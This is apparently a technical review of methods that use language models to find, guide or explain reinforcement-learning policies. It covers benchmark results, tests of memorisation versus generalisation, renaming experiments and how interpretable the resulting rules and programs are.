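Much of that weak result is due to the model's small size. When Zhou and colleagues tested the same model on CartPole, it scored 21, while a 14-billion-parameter version scored 162 and GPT-4o scored 478. Debnath and Roy Choudhury also built a system that restarted the search whenever a language model stopped making progress. It averaged 499, but they credit the restarts for most of the improvement. About 39% of the model's answers were unusable, and the system replaced them with random proposals.

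Linear policies also vary in how easy they are to understand. The Mountain Car policy has three numbers, and a person can see at once what it does. The Walker policy has 108, because each of six joint torques depends on 17 measurements and a constant. Anyone could check the arithmetic for one step, but few people could predict from the numbers how the robot will walk.

Larger policies are a problem for ProPS too. With neural networks of 100 to 375 parameters, its average on Swimmer fell from 219 to 85 or lower. But it did well on a 70-parameter table-tennis stroke, landing the ball an average of 7 centimetres from the target, compared with 40 for OpenAI-ES. The method seems to work best with small policies, which are also the easiest to read.

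### What the written reasons can explain

Zhou and colleagues also base their claim of transparency on the reasons the model writes for its proposals. They give one example of these reasons, from CartPole, and report no test of whether the reasons are faithful.

The prompt asks GPT-4o for the new parameters on the first line and an explanation on the second. The model writes its answer in order, so the parameters are already fixed when the explanation begins, and the text of the explanation cannot influence them. It cannot influence later proposals either, because the list the model reads in the next round contains only parameters and returns.

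The model writes each explanation after choosing the numbers, to justify that choice. The explanation could still be accurate if the same patterns in the data led the model to both the numbers and the words. Asking for an explanation may also change the numbers, and Zhou and colleagues found in early trials that asking for reasons improved the search.

In *SAS-Prompt*, by contrast, the model analyses what each parameter does before it proposes new values, so its analysis can affect the proposal. Faithfulness tests would be needed to show whether it does, but the paper reports none.

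In the method of Abu Hara and colleagues, one call to the language model proposes parameters, as in ProPS. In a second call, the model diagnoses the agent's behaviour from a record of what it did and revises the parameters. With this addition, the 20-billion-parameter model matched or beat ProPS+ on all ten tasks, so evidence about behaviour helps the search.

The diagnoses were often wrong, however. In one variant, the model saw the best, worst and median runs of each policy, and it tended to focus on fixing the worst run even when the policy usually succeeded. Abu Hara and colleagues call this salience bias, and it accounted for 76.6% of the cases in which a revision made a CartPole policy worse.

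In a related experiment on a pole-balancing task, the system did much better when it checked its revisions. Its average return was about 141 when it accepted every revision and about 380 when it kept a revision only if the return did not fall. Readers would need to be just as cautious about the diagnoses, since a sensible account of what went wrong can lead to a worse policy.

### Policies written as Python programs

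ProPS needs a person to decide in advance which parameters the policy has. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, object that this limits what the policy can express. In their method, Prompted Policy Optimization (PromptPO), the language model writes the whole policy as a Python program.

The prompt describes the states and actions and includes the reward function's code, but not the rules by which actions change the state. Google's Gemini 3 Pro first writes code that computes useful statistics about a run. It then writes ten candidate policies, and the system tries them all. The model gets back the best one with its results and writes a few sentences comparing it with earlier attempts. These comments stay in the prompt when the model writes the next ten candidates, so here they can influence later policies.

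Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill tested PromptPO in 19 environments, with three runs in each. It matched or beat the best standard algorithm in 15 of them, although two of those were mazes that neither method solved. In 11, it needed less than a tenth as much interaction with the environment.

All four clear losses were in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where the policy controls the torque at each joint of a robot. PromptPO did well on only one of the six MuJoCo tasks, a simple reaching arm. On Swimmer, it matched the baseline after much more interaction. It learned faster than the baseline on each of four tasks with a simulated robot arm, where an action moves the gripper in a given direction. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suspect that language models do poorly at fine control that is hard to reason about in words. The two groups of tasks also differ in other ways, so this remains a hypothesis.

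The baselines start with no prior knowledge, while Gemini was trained on a large body of human writing. Gemini is also given the reward formula, whereas a standard algorithm receives only the resulting numbers. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill chose this unequal comparison deliberately to test how far prior knowledge can replace experience. Their results support the claim that semantic knowledge improves sample efficiency, but they do not account for the resources used to train the language model.

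PromptPO is also stronger evidence than ProPS that language makes policies transparent, because nobody told PromptPO's model to keep its policies simple. For the robots, it wrote proportional controllers, which push harder the further the robot is from where it should be. For simulated insulin dosing, pandemic restrictions and motorway traffic, it wrote rules of thumb and refined them. The model probably favours such forms because it learned to program from code that people wrote for other people.

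Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill did not measure how long or complex the programs were, or ask anyone to predict what the programs would do. They also did not compare them with programs found by evolutionary search, which needs no language model. In some grid mazes, PromptPO's policy recalculates a route at every step from estimated probabilities, so a reader would have to run the calculation to know the next move.

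### Generalisation or memory

Most benchmarks are public, so language models have probably been trained on their documentation and many published solutions. A high score may therefore reflect memorization, which would make it weak evidence of how the method would perform on a new problem.

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill tested PromptPO on Point Maze, where a policy steers a ball through a maze to a goal. When they used the standard layout, the language model wrote out the map from the public documentation, although it had no internet access and the prompt did not contain the map. When they replaced the maze with a new one, PromptPO needed several rounds of feedback but still matched the best standard algorithm. In a post with the same title as their paper, they report that PromptPO used a seventh as much interaction with the environment.

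A language model also searched the generated policies for other signs of copied solutions. This search can find a reproduced map, but it is less likely to detect that a model had learned in training roughly which settings work for a well-known robot.

NoiseWorld, a stronger test, is a set of randomly generated ten-by-ten grids. The agent starts in one corner and earns 1,000 points for reaching the opposite one, minus a point for each step. Every cell has a number for its type. Type 0 is free and type 1 is a wall. Leaving a type 2 cell sometimes fails, and trying to leave a type 3 cell sometimes sends the agent back to the start. Type 4 ends the run with a penalty of 1,000 points. PromptPO receives the numbers but no explanation of what they do.

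On three boards of this kind, the model came close to the best possible return in its first round, before revising anything. Its programs estimate from experience how likely each move is to work, then use a standard planning algorithm to find a route. The model could not have memorised these boards. It chose a general method itself and applied it to a new case, which is a form of generalisation.

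The boards still have some familiar features. Programmers commonly use 0 for a free cell and 1 for a wall, and finding a route through a grid is a textbook exercise. The other two boards add a rule that is much harder to guess. The agent earns nothing for reaching the goal unless it has visited a cell of type 5 and then one of type 6. PromptPO and the standard algorithms failed on both boards. When the prompt for one of these boards included an explanation of the rule, PromptPO wrote a policy that followed it. Its knowledge helped when the new task worked like tasks people have written about, but otherwise it needed either an explanation or a better way to explore.

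A smaller experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that language models can also learn a general search skill. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on 2,000 examples from continuous Mountain Car, then tested it on two tasks it had not been trained on. Its average score rose from 56 to 101 on a pole-balancing task and from 0.52 to 0.66 on Pong. Both scores are still far below the maximum and vary a lot between trials.

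Memorisation is a greater concern for ProPS+ than for plain ProPS. Plain ProPS doesn't tell the model what the numbers mean, so there is little for it to recognise, but ProPS+ describes well-known tasks in words taken largely from their public documentation. The description could improve results by helping the model understand the task or by helping it recall a known solution, and Zhou and colleagues ran no experiment that separates the two.

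A small change to Nim would show whether a model was working through the rules or repeating the answer to the usual game. If players could take up to four sticks, the winning first move from ten would be to take four, leaving six. A model repeating the usual answer would take one.

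## Controlled experiments on language guidance, with the meaning kept or removed

A language model can also guide an ordinary learning algorithm. The language model only influences which actions the algorithm tries, and the algorithm still learns from reward which ones work. Researchers can run the same learner with and without the guidance. They can also keep the guidance but disguise the words, to test whether the guidance helps because of what the words mean.

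### A shortlist of actions

Yan and colleagues tested their use of a language model as an action prior mainly in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as putting a phone on an armchair. The player chooses among up to 50 actions and earns one point for finishing the chore, with no reward along the way. Their value-based method, DQN-Prior, chooses among five suggestions from the language model according to their estimated values. The language model is given the situation, the chore and the allowed actions, and a simple rule matches each of its suggestions to an allowed action. A second network estimates the values, using BERT, an older language model whose weights stay fixed, and a small part that learns. DQN-Prior updates these estimates as in Q-learning, except that it looks for the best next action only among the five suggestions for the new situation.

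Ordinary Q-learning takes the highest value over all actions, including ones the agent has never tried. The estimates for untried actions can be badly wrong, and taking the maximum tends to select the most exaggerated one. Restricting the maximum to a shortlist of actions leaves fewer chances for this error. The restriction should help most in offline learning, where the agent has only a fixed recording of earlier play and can't try an action to find out that it was overrated.

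In a cooking game, the learner had to learn from such recordings how to chop a tomato and a lettuce and serve a salad. With a recording of 1,186 moves, a standard offline method called CQL scored 0.32, roughly what an agent earns for chopping the vegetables without serving them. The same method with the shortlist scored 1.01. Without the shortlist, CQL still failed with about 12,000 moves but succeeded with about 24,000, scoring 1.33. The shortlist therefore reduced the data needed by at least 90%, though CQL could also master the task without it.

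DQN-Prior also learned faster than ordinary Q-learning when it could explore for itself. In the salad game and Frozen Lake, the language model could not solve the task alone, but the learner succeeded by choosing among the model's suggestions. Mistakes like the one that spoiled GPT-4o's own policy for the slippery ice do less damage when a learner can correct them.

In the policy-based version, a small language model, Flan-T5, chooses the actions. A standard algorithm adjusts its weights to increase reward, and a KL penalty pulls its choices towards the larger model's suggestions. Flan-T5 did much better with the penalty than without it, and about as well as DQN-Prior, but it was more sensitive to the size of α. After training, it no longer needs the larger model, whereas DQN-Prior needs suggestions at every step.

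Yan and colleagues trained DQN-Prior on 28 chores and tested it on 26 new ones. They repeated this with values learned offline, and with a larger language model making the suggestions during the test. The table gives the share of chores completed.

| Who chooses the action | Trained chores | New chores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 7B alone | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Qwen-1.5 7B, with values learned online | 0.62 | 0.38 |
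| Qwen-1.5 7B, with values learned offline | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Qwen-1.5 32B alone | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-1.5 32B, with values learned offline | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The learned values carried over to new chores. Picking at random from five independent suggestions would be no better than following a single one, so the rise from 0.04 to 0.46 must come from the values. It is less clear how much the prior contributed to this transfer. Yan and colleagues give no score on the new chores for a learner trained without the shortlist, and BERT's knowledge of language may have helped the values carry over.

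### Priors at the root of a tree search

*PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) adds a language model to an agent that plans ahead. The agent has a world model, a network that predicts each move's result and reward. Before each move, the agent uses it to simulate 25 possible continuations, which form a tree with the present situation at its root. The search follows branches that have a high estimated value or a high prior probability, and the prior has less influence on a branch the more often the search visits it. The agent then favours the move it explored most.

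PriorZero uses the language model only at the root of the search tree, because only the present situation has a text description. The world model represents imagined situations as lists of numbers. At the root, the prior is the average of the language model's probabilities and the world model's. Deeper in the tree, the prior comes from the world model alone.

In the text adventure *Detective*, for example, the agent keeps walking north into a closet and back out, although the game's text says there is no reason to be there. The world model still gives north a probability of 0.59 and west 0.24, while the language model gives north 0.02 and west 0.95. Averaging the two gives north about 0.3 and west about 0.6, so the search picks west and the loop ends. Multiplying them, as in the KL formula, would have left north with about 5%. Averaging is more cautious because a language model that is confident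 and wrong can't rule out a move.

The language model is also trained. After every 2,000 updates of the world model, it receives 200 updates that make an action more likely if it turned out better than the world model predicted. Xiong and colleagues compared PriorZero with UniZero, which has the same world model and search but no language model prior. In three runs on each of four text adventures, PriorZero reached high scores sooner in two games and finished with higher scores in the other two.

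They also trained both systems on 18 levels of BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as "go to the red ball". PriorZero averaged 0.82 and UniZero 0.79. On SynthLoc, a level whose instructions use phrases like "to the left of", PriorZero scored 0.96 and UniZero scored 0. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the SynthLoc gap alone would raise PriorZero's average by 0.05 relative to UniZero's, and the averages differ by only 0.03. The averages come from three runs and the single-level results from two, so UniZero may not have failed on SynthLoc in every run.

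The planning contributed at least as much as the language model. On five BabyAI levels with several rooms or steps, the trained language model alone scored about zero, while the full system scored 0.90 or more. Performance in the text games also collapsed without the search, although the ablations that failed were run only once each. The agents were tested on the same games and levels they trained on, so the experiments show faster and better learning but give little evidence about performance on new tasks.

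### Learning which instructions work on a robot

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Such models handle short, familiar instructions fairly well but often fail at longer ones. *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning* (Bhatia, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) presents Semantic Action Reinforcement Learning (SARL), which keeps the model's weights fixed and uses reinforcement learning to find out which instructions to give it. Each action in SARL is an instruction to the model.

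Given the scene and the task, a general vision-language model proposes a few short commands. A value network estimates how useful each would be in the current situation, and SARL picks one, favouring those with higher estimates. The robot model turns the command into movement, and the value network learns from the outcome.

One task on a real robot arm was to move a hammer to a plate and then grasp a mushroom. When given that instruction, the robot model moved the mushroom to the plate and picked up a spoon. A vision-language model choosing the commands without reinforcement learning generally did better, but on this task its commands kept referring to the hammer by name, and the robot kept reaching for the spoon. SARL learned to guide the arm with spatial commands such as "move right".

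Across four real tasks and ten simulated ones, SARL raised success rates from near zero to as much as 80% within 60 to 100 episodes. In simulation, it outperformed the original model on five tasks and matched it on one that was already nearly solved, while no method solved the other four. On the real robot, each score comes from ten attempts, so a score of 80% is consistent with a true success rate between about 45% and 97%.

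Two other reinforcement learning methods, which adjust the robot's movements under a fixed instruction, learned nothing on several of the tasks. The comparison favours SARL in some ways. In simulation, only SARL could use a command that returns the arm to its starting position, which Bhatia and colleagues found necessary for linking skills together. On the real robot, SARL and one of the other methods started with three demonstrations per task, but the third method could not use them.

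SARL's value network receives only a command's position in a list of up to 100 commands, not its words. Bhatia and colleagues chose this design because, when they tried standard numerical representations of the text, they found it hard to generalise the robot's behaviour from one command to another. The model that proposes the commands and the model that carries them out still use the words' meaning, but the value network between them treats "drop" and "release" as unrelated symbols.

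This limits how far the commands explain the robot's behavior. A person can read the sequence of instructions, which is more than most robot controllers offer, but SARL keeps any command that works, whether or not its words fit the result. If "grasp the spoon" reliably made the arm pick up the hammer, SARL would learn to use it, and the record would mislead a reader. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) looks for such mismatches by replacing a noun in the instruction, for example "ketchup" with "milk" when both are in the scene. If the robot still takes the ketchup, the noun is not controlling its choice.

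Bhatia and colleagues trained SARL on each task separately and did not test the trained value network on other tasks, so they leave open whether it can generalise.

### Tasks that come as numbers

Household chores and robot instructions suit a language model because people often write about them. *PARL* (Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger, 2025) instead uses three tasks whose states are naturally numbers. The agent is GPT-4o with fixed weights, and it learns only by reading a growing record of its own earlier states, actions and rewards, up to 100 episodes. Two control conditions show where its skill comes from. One replaces the rewards in the record with random ones, and the other removes the earlier episodes. The table gives average rewards over 100 test episodes, with PPO, a standard algorithm, for comparison.

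| | Blackjack | Frozen Lake | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full record | 0.20 | 0.66 | −697 |
| GPT-4o, random rewards in the record | −0.12 | 0 | −808 |
| GPT-4o, no earlier episodes | −0.07 | 0 | −569 |
| PPO, after 100,000 episodes | 0.04 | 0.67 | −100 |

Blackjack is the clearest case of knowledge replacing experience. Without any earlier episodes, GPT-4o did nearly as well as PPO and two other trained algorithms, which scored −0.04 and −0.02. With the full record of earlier episodes, it scored 0.20, but luck must explain part of that score because even perfect play loses slightly on average in this simple form of blackjack.

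In Frozen Lake, GPT-4o never reached the goal without a record of real rewards, so prior knowledge alone was not enough. The comparison with PPO may be unfair, however, because the two agents may have played on different versions of the lake. GPT-4o's runs averaged 6.4 moves and PPO's about 35. The shortest route takes six moves, and on the usual slippery ice an agent would slide too often to follow it in two-thirds of its runs.

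In Taxi, the agent has to pick up a passenger and drop them off elsewhere. No method completed a trip, but PPO learned to avoid illegal pick-ups and drop-offs, which each carry a 10-point penalty. Judging by its score, GPT-4o made about 66 of them in a run of 100 moves, and it did worse with the record of earlier episodes than without it.

Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger also varied how GPT-4o received the state. Frozen Lake gives a position as a single number, such as 6, which a short script can turn into "row 1, column 2 in a 4x4 grid". With the script, the average training reward reached 1 after 32 episodes, compared with 0.55 at the end of training without it. Blackjack showed a similar gap. Both versions contain the same information, so the words helped by sparing the model some arithmetic, not by drawing on knowledge about ice or card games. Putting a state into words can therefore raise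 returns for reasons that have little to do with meaning.

### People in a disguised game

A more direct test of meaning is to keep a task's rules the same and change only what things look like or are called. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) did this with people in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a small game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and opens a door. Players were not told the goal. Each version had 120 players, and nobody played twice.

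| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal but need unusual key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with disguised empty space, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
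| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Hiding what the objects were more than doubled the time people took, and misleading pictures were worse than no pictures. A wrong prior therefore hurt people more than a missing one, as the theory of priors predicts for a learner. Losing the names and uses of particular objects hurt them less than losing the ability to tell objects from background, or the rule that things that look alike behave alike. These general assumptions are harder to put into words than "keys open doors", and a language model's advice about named objects would not replace them.

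Dubey and colleagues also gave a simpler game to a reinforcement learning agent that seeks out surprising situations. People needed 3,000 key presses for the original version of this game and 6,500 for a disguised version. The agent needed about four million for either version because it had no knowledge of princesses or ladders to begin with.

### Text games without readable text

In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) found that an agent can read text without depending on its meaning. They trained an agent on 12 text adventures, including *Zork I*. It used one small network to read descriptions and another to read actions, both trained from scratch. In a second version, they replaced every text with a fixed random code, so "move rug" became something like 0x3a04, and two descriptions that differed by one word got unrelated codes. A third version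 kept the actions readable but cut each description to the name of the location.

The agent earned an average of 21% of the available points with the full text, 25% with random codes, and 12% with location names only. The codes lowered the final score in just one game, *Zork I*, from 39.4 to 35.5. The agent needed a way to tell situations apart, which it still had with random codes but lost with only location names.

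The set-up made memorisation easy. Each game started the same way and had the same random events every time, and the program listed the valid actions at each step. When Yao and colleagues varied the random events, the scores with text and with codes were both about 17%, so predictable events were not the only reason that codes worked as well as text.

Three of the four text adventures in the PriorZero experiments are among these 12, and PriorZero also receives the list of valid actions. A high score in these games is therefore weak evidence that an agent uses meaning. The comparison with UniZero is better evidence, because only PriorZero uses a language model. But the ablations remove, freeze or resize parts of the system, and none keeps the language model while disguising the words in its input.

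The blindfold experiment also doesn't show that meaning is useless to learners. The agent's reading networks started with no knowledge of English, so replacing the words with codes took away nothing they knew before training. A language model starts with a great deal of that knowledge, and disguising the words could hurt its performance as much as disguising the spikes hurt people's.

### Renaming things for language models

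High scores on familiar tasks may reflect memorisation, so researchers now also test language-model agents in unfamiliar environments, as in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026). Renaming the objects and actions in a familiar task is an easy way to make it unfamiliar.

Removing the meaning from names usually makes a language model perform worse. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a language model proposes rules for how an environment works, and a program checks them against recorded experience. Replacing the names of environments and objects with less informative labels lowered performance across the environments. The model could still learn from the recorded events, so this is fairly direct evidence that the names supplied information missing from the data.

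*Show-Harness* (2026) tests whether a robot command's name helps a model beyond telling it what the command does. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro moved a robot arm with six commands, one for each direction. The commands had either meaningful names or arbitrary symbols, and the prompt either explained their physical effects or did not. The researchers tested each combination in 20 trials of picking up a block or a banana and putting it on a plate. With an explanation, the symbols worked almost as well as the names. Names without an explanation were usable but less efficient. With symbols and no explanation, the model had to try each command and watch what happened, and it succeeded in 1 of 20 trials. It identified only 23% of the effects correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing among six directions.

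The model thus hardly needed the familiar words, as long as it received the same information in another form. But it was very poor at getting that information from experience. For such a model, a meaningful name mainly serves as brief, incomplete instructions. An ordinary learner, by contrast, can get the information from experience. Random codes did not hurt the text-game agent, which had 100,000 steps to learn what each one did.

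Renaming objects can also create difficulties. *Lomekwi* (2026) tested whether language models can discover how to use tools, first replacing object names with nonsense words such as "skond" and "varmkey". The model invented a fantasy game around these words, with false victory messages, and solved 24 of 40 episodes, sometimes by brute force. The paper then tried random strings such as 5GOSZE6r. The model lost track of what it was holding, tried to use objects that did not exist, and solved none of the 40 episodes. Single letters worked best, since they suggest little and are easy to copy.

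A score can drop after renaming because the model has lost useful knowledge or because it struggles with the new labels. The second cause could explain some of the losses in other renaming experiments. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), for instance, renames potions "dax" and ingredients "blicket", words that psychologists use in studies of learning. A good control is to rename the objects and also explain the new names, as the robot experiment did, because a recovered score would show that the labels did not cause the drop.

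All these renamings remove meaning without reversing it, so they can't show how badly a language model would do in a world where keys are deadly and spikes open doors. A semantic prior is most likely to do harm when meanings are reversed in this way, as they were in the misleading pictures shown to human players.

### Whether meaning helps on new tasks

An agent can memorise what to do on the task it trained on, so a new task is a better test of whether meaning helps. Yao and colleagues froze the reading networks of agents trained on *Zork I* and trained the rest of each agent on a related game, *Zork III*, for 10,000 steps. The agent with random codes scored about 0.3 out of 7. The ordinary reading agent scored lower, so having read *Zork I* in English gave it no advantage.

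A third agent scored about 1 out of 7. During its training on *Zork I*, it also had to generate the text of each action from the descriptions before and after it. This forced its networks to keep track of what the text was about, and descriptions with similar meanings ended up with similar representations. No agent trained on *Zork III* from scratch scored above about 0.4, even with ten times as many steps. The third agent's score is still low, and this is only one pair of games. But the result suggests that language helps an agent generalise only if training makes the agent represent what the words mean, which reward alone may not do.

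The ALFWorld results suggest the same thing, since BERT had already learned a good deal about word meanings before the value network was trained on any chores. But the new chores closely resembled the old ones, because all of them involved finding an object and putting it somewhere.

Yan and colleagues tested new chores but kept the ordinary names, and the renaming experiments do not test whether a trained policy carries over to new chores. Combining these experiments would give a stronger test. Researchers could train an agent on some chores and test it on new ones, once with ordinary names and once with single letters and a short glossary. If guidance from a language model helped on the new chores only when the names were meaningful, their meaning would be the likely cause.

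### What the experiments measure besides return

Nearly all of these results are returns, success rates or completion times. They support the claim that semantics helps agents learn from less experience and, to a lesser extent, the claim about generalisation. They don't measure whether people understand the resulting agents better.

Yao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a language model to name the skills that an agent learns. If the agent was carrying coffee before using a skill and has delivered it afterwards, the model labels the skill "act(coffee, office)". They write that these labels provide "inherent interpretability", but the results they summarise concern data efficiency, obeying constraints and transfer to similar tasks. Each label describes what a skill achieves. Because the skill itself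 is a policy learned by deep Q-learning, the label doesn't show what route the agent will take or what would make it fail.

A few measurements come closer to showing how predictable an agent is. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) gave language-model agents the same situation 100 times and counted their choices. The choices changed substantially when only the meanings attached to the game changed. Predicting such an agent therefore requires knowing how its task is worded as well as what the rules are.

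Xiong and colleagues measured how widely the search in *Zork I* spreads across possible moves. Early in training, PriorZero's search concentrated on fewer moves than UniZero's, as expected of an agent that follows a prior. Later it spread more widely than UniZero's, while PriorZero still scored higher. Since the agent's choices follow the search, the prior may have made them easier to predict at first and harder to predict later.

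Human players were much more predictable when the objects kept their meaning. In the original version of Dubey and colleagues' game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, as an observer who knew what keys are for could have predicted. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players reached the key first.

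## Inspection of policies built from named concepts, rules and programs

When a policy is a short decision tree, a few rules or a small program, people can read it and work out what the agent will do. Language models can help build such policies by naming the features that matter, defining the words in the rules, or writing the whole program. People who read these policies have found faults in them, as well as names and comments that don't match what the policy computes.

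### A decision tree over features that a model names

A decision tree picks an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. The tests need inputs that mean something to people, but a game screen supplies only pixels. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models*, present SILVA, a system that gets these inputs with the help of language models that can read images. It has four steps:

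1. GPT-4o receives a screenshot and a short description of the game, and lists the features that matter for decisions. The researchers ask it 50 times and keep the most common answer. For the Atari game Skiing, the list includes the positions of the skier, the next gate and the nearest tree, and the skier's horizontal speed.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes code that computes these features from the image, again in 50 attempts. The researchers discard programs that crash or always give the same output, then choose one from the largest group whose outputs agree.
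3. This code is too slow for training, so a small image network learns to reproduce its outputs from 7,000 screenshots.
4. Reinforcement learning trains a decision tree on the network's outputs.

Each branch of the finished tree compares one feature with a threshold. A strict yes-or-no test is hard to train, because a small change in the threshold usually changes nothing. During training, each test therefore produces a value between 0 and 1:

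y = σ(α(wx − b))

Here x is the feature, w and b set the threshold, α sets how sharp the test is, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. After training, the answer is yes if α(wx − b) is positive and no otherwise. Each path through the tree ends with a short linear formula for each action, and these formulas set the actions' probabilities. In a game with six actions, a reader who has followed the tests must still compare six formulas.

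Li and colleagues tested SILVA on Skiing, Boxing and a version of CartPole that shows the agent only images. In all three, the tree earned more reward than a neural network that used the same features. It came close to a neural network trained on the raw images in Skiing and Boxing, and beat it in CartPole. They didn't measure how well people understood the trees, but cited an earlier user study that found similar trees interpretable as long as they were small.

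The researchers describe SILVA as working without a human in the loop, but they wrote the function that finds objects by colour and outline, and they adapted the code for speeds by hand.

### Rules whose words get their meaning from training

*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2025) uses logical rules that a language model writes for each game. In Kangaroo, where the player climbs ladders to reach a child at the top of the screen, one rule is to go right if the player is left of a ladder and on the same level.

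The right definition of "left of" depends on the game. In Kangaroo, a ladder on another floor is no use, so the definition has to account for height. In Skiing, the player has to steer before reaching the flags, so the definition should cover positions to the left of a flag and some way uphill from it. Experts wrote these definitions by hand in BlendRL, the earlier system that GRAIL extends.

GRAIL learns each definition as a small neural network. The inputs are the horizontal and vertical distances between the player and an object, and the output runs from 0 for false to 1 for true. Training optimises for reward but also penalises a definition for differing from a rough version that a language model wrote as code. The algorithm calculates this penalty by comparing the two versions at every point of a 49-by-49 grid of distances. The penalty can shrink during training so that experience counts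 for more.

Shindo and colleagues first trained the rules in simplified games without enemies. The table gives average returns over three training runs. Higher returns are better, and the scores in Skiing are negative.

| | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained with PPO | 1,045 | 453 | −5,492 |
| Rules with experts' definitions | 3,683 | 983 | not tested |
| Rules with Claude's definitions, unchanged | 910 | 559 | −5,388 |
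| Rules with definitions learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 | −5,086 |
| GRAIL, guided by Claude's definitions | 3,625 | 981 | −5,021 |

GRAIL nearly matched the experts' definitions and clearly beat the neural network. But the language model's guidance made a large difference only in Kangaroo. In the other two games, definitions learned from reward alone did almost as well.

In the full games, Shindo and colleagues kept the learned definitions and added a neural policy, which takes more control when enemies are near. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude scored 8,155 and reached the child 0.79 times per game, while the version with experts' definitions scored 5,925 and reached the child 3.48 times. In Seaquest, a submarine game, GRAIL with Claude scored 868 and the neural network scored 2,216. But GRAIL with Claude fully rescued six divers 0.87 times per game, which neither the neural network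 nor the version with experts' definitions ever did. The rules explain only part of these agents' behaviour, because the neural policy also affects their actions.

To check interpretability, the researchers drew each definition as a heat map and inspected it. Nobody could usefully read the roughly 2,300 weights in each network, but each network has only two inputs, so a single picture can show everything it computes.

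### Programs improved by evolutionary search

A program can combine tests, formulas and memory in ways that a tree or a list of rules cannot. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, present a method called MLES that keeps a pool of 16 Python programs and improves them in four repeated steps:

1. It picks parent programs from the pool, favouring those with high scores.
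2. GPT-4o-mini receives their code and a short summary of the idea behind each. For some requests, it also receives pictures of what the agent did, such as the path of a spacecraft.
3. The model writes a new program. Depending on the request, it tries a different strategy, builds on what the parents have in common, corrects a fault visible in the pictures, or adjusts the numbers.
4. The system runs the new program, scores it and keeps the best 16.

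The search uses 2,000 requests to the model, which cost about 42 cents for the Car Racing task. The table gives average scores over five searches, on training situations and new ones. In Lunar Lander, a score above 1 means the spacecraft always landed safely. In Car Racing, 100 means the car completed every track.

| | Lunar Lander, training | Lunar Lander, new | Car Racing, training | Car Racing, new |
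|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (neural network) | 1.02 | 0.51 | 79.8 | 71.7 |
| PPO (neural network) | 1.03 | 0.85 | 99.2 | 94.5 |
| Similar search without pictures | 1.05 | 0.78 | 89.8 | 79.3 |
| MLES | 1.09 | 0.82 | 98.1 | 96.4 |

MLES did about as well as PPO, and the pictures helped. To check readability, Hu and colleagues showed the programs to 20 computer science graduate students, who said they could understand the code and found the comments particularly helpful. Nobody tested whether the students could predict what the programs would do.

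*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar search for two-player games. In each of 20 rounds, the system plays the existing programs against each other and calculates an equilibrium, a mixture of programs that none of them can beat on average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the code of the programs in the mixture, or a summary of it, and writes a new program to beat the mixture. The model may revise the new program several times before the system adds it to the existing ones.

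They tested the method on rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 throws against 43 hand-written opponents. The version with the best balance of average and worst results won about 160 more throws per match than it lost, while a neural baseline lost by 109. In a small poker game, the best version won an average of 49 chips over 100 hands, compared with 13 for the neural baseline.

However, the neural baseline was weak. An earlier algorithm that uses no language model had won by 165 throws against the same rock-paper-scissors opponents, and its worst defeat was smaller. The researchers also asked whether the programs were "demonstrably more interpretable" than neural networks, but the only evidence is their own reading of the best programs. PromptPO's Python policies have not been tested with readers either.

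In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), coding agents write policies for cooperative games and log their trials in an experiment ledger, which is meant to make the search for a policy interpretable. Like the written reasons in ProPS, the ledger describes that search rather than how the finished policy chooses its actions.

### A Lunar Lander policy, read aloud

The best Lunar Lander program that MLES found is short enough to explain in full. The landing pad is at position zero, and the program first calculates four numbers:

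- target tilt = 0.5 × horizontal position + 0.5 × horizontal speed, kept between −0.6 and 0.6
- target height = 0.3 × distance to the side of the pad + 0.7 × vertical speed squared
- turn = 1.6 × (target tilt − tilt) − 1.2 × speed of rotation
- lift = 1.3 × (target height − height) − 0.4 × vertical speed

If a leg is touching the ground, the program sets turn to zero and subtracts a further 0.4 × vertical speed from lift. It then chooses an engine:

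- If lift is above 0.10 and larger than the size of turn, fire the main engine.
- Otherwise, if turn is above 0.15, fire the left engine.
- Otherwise, if turn is below −0.15, fire the right engine.
- Otherwise, do nothing.

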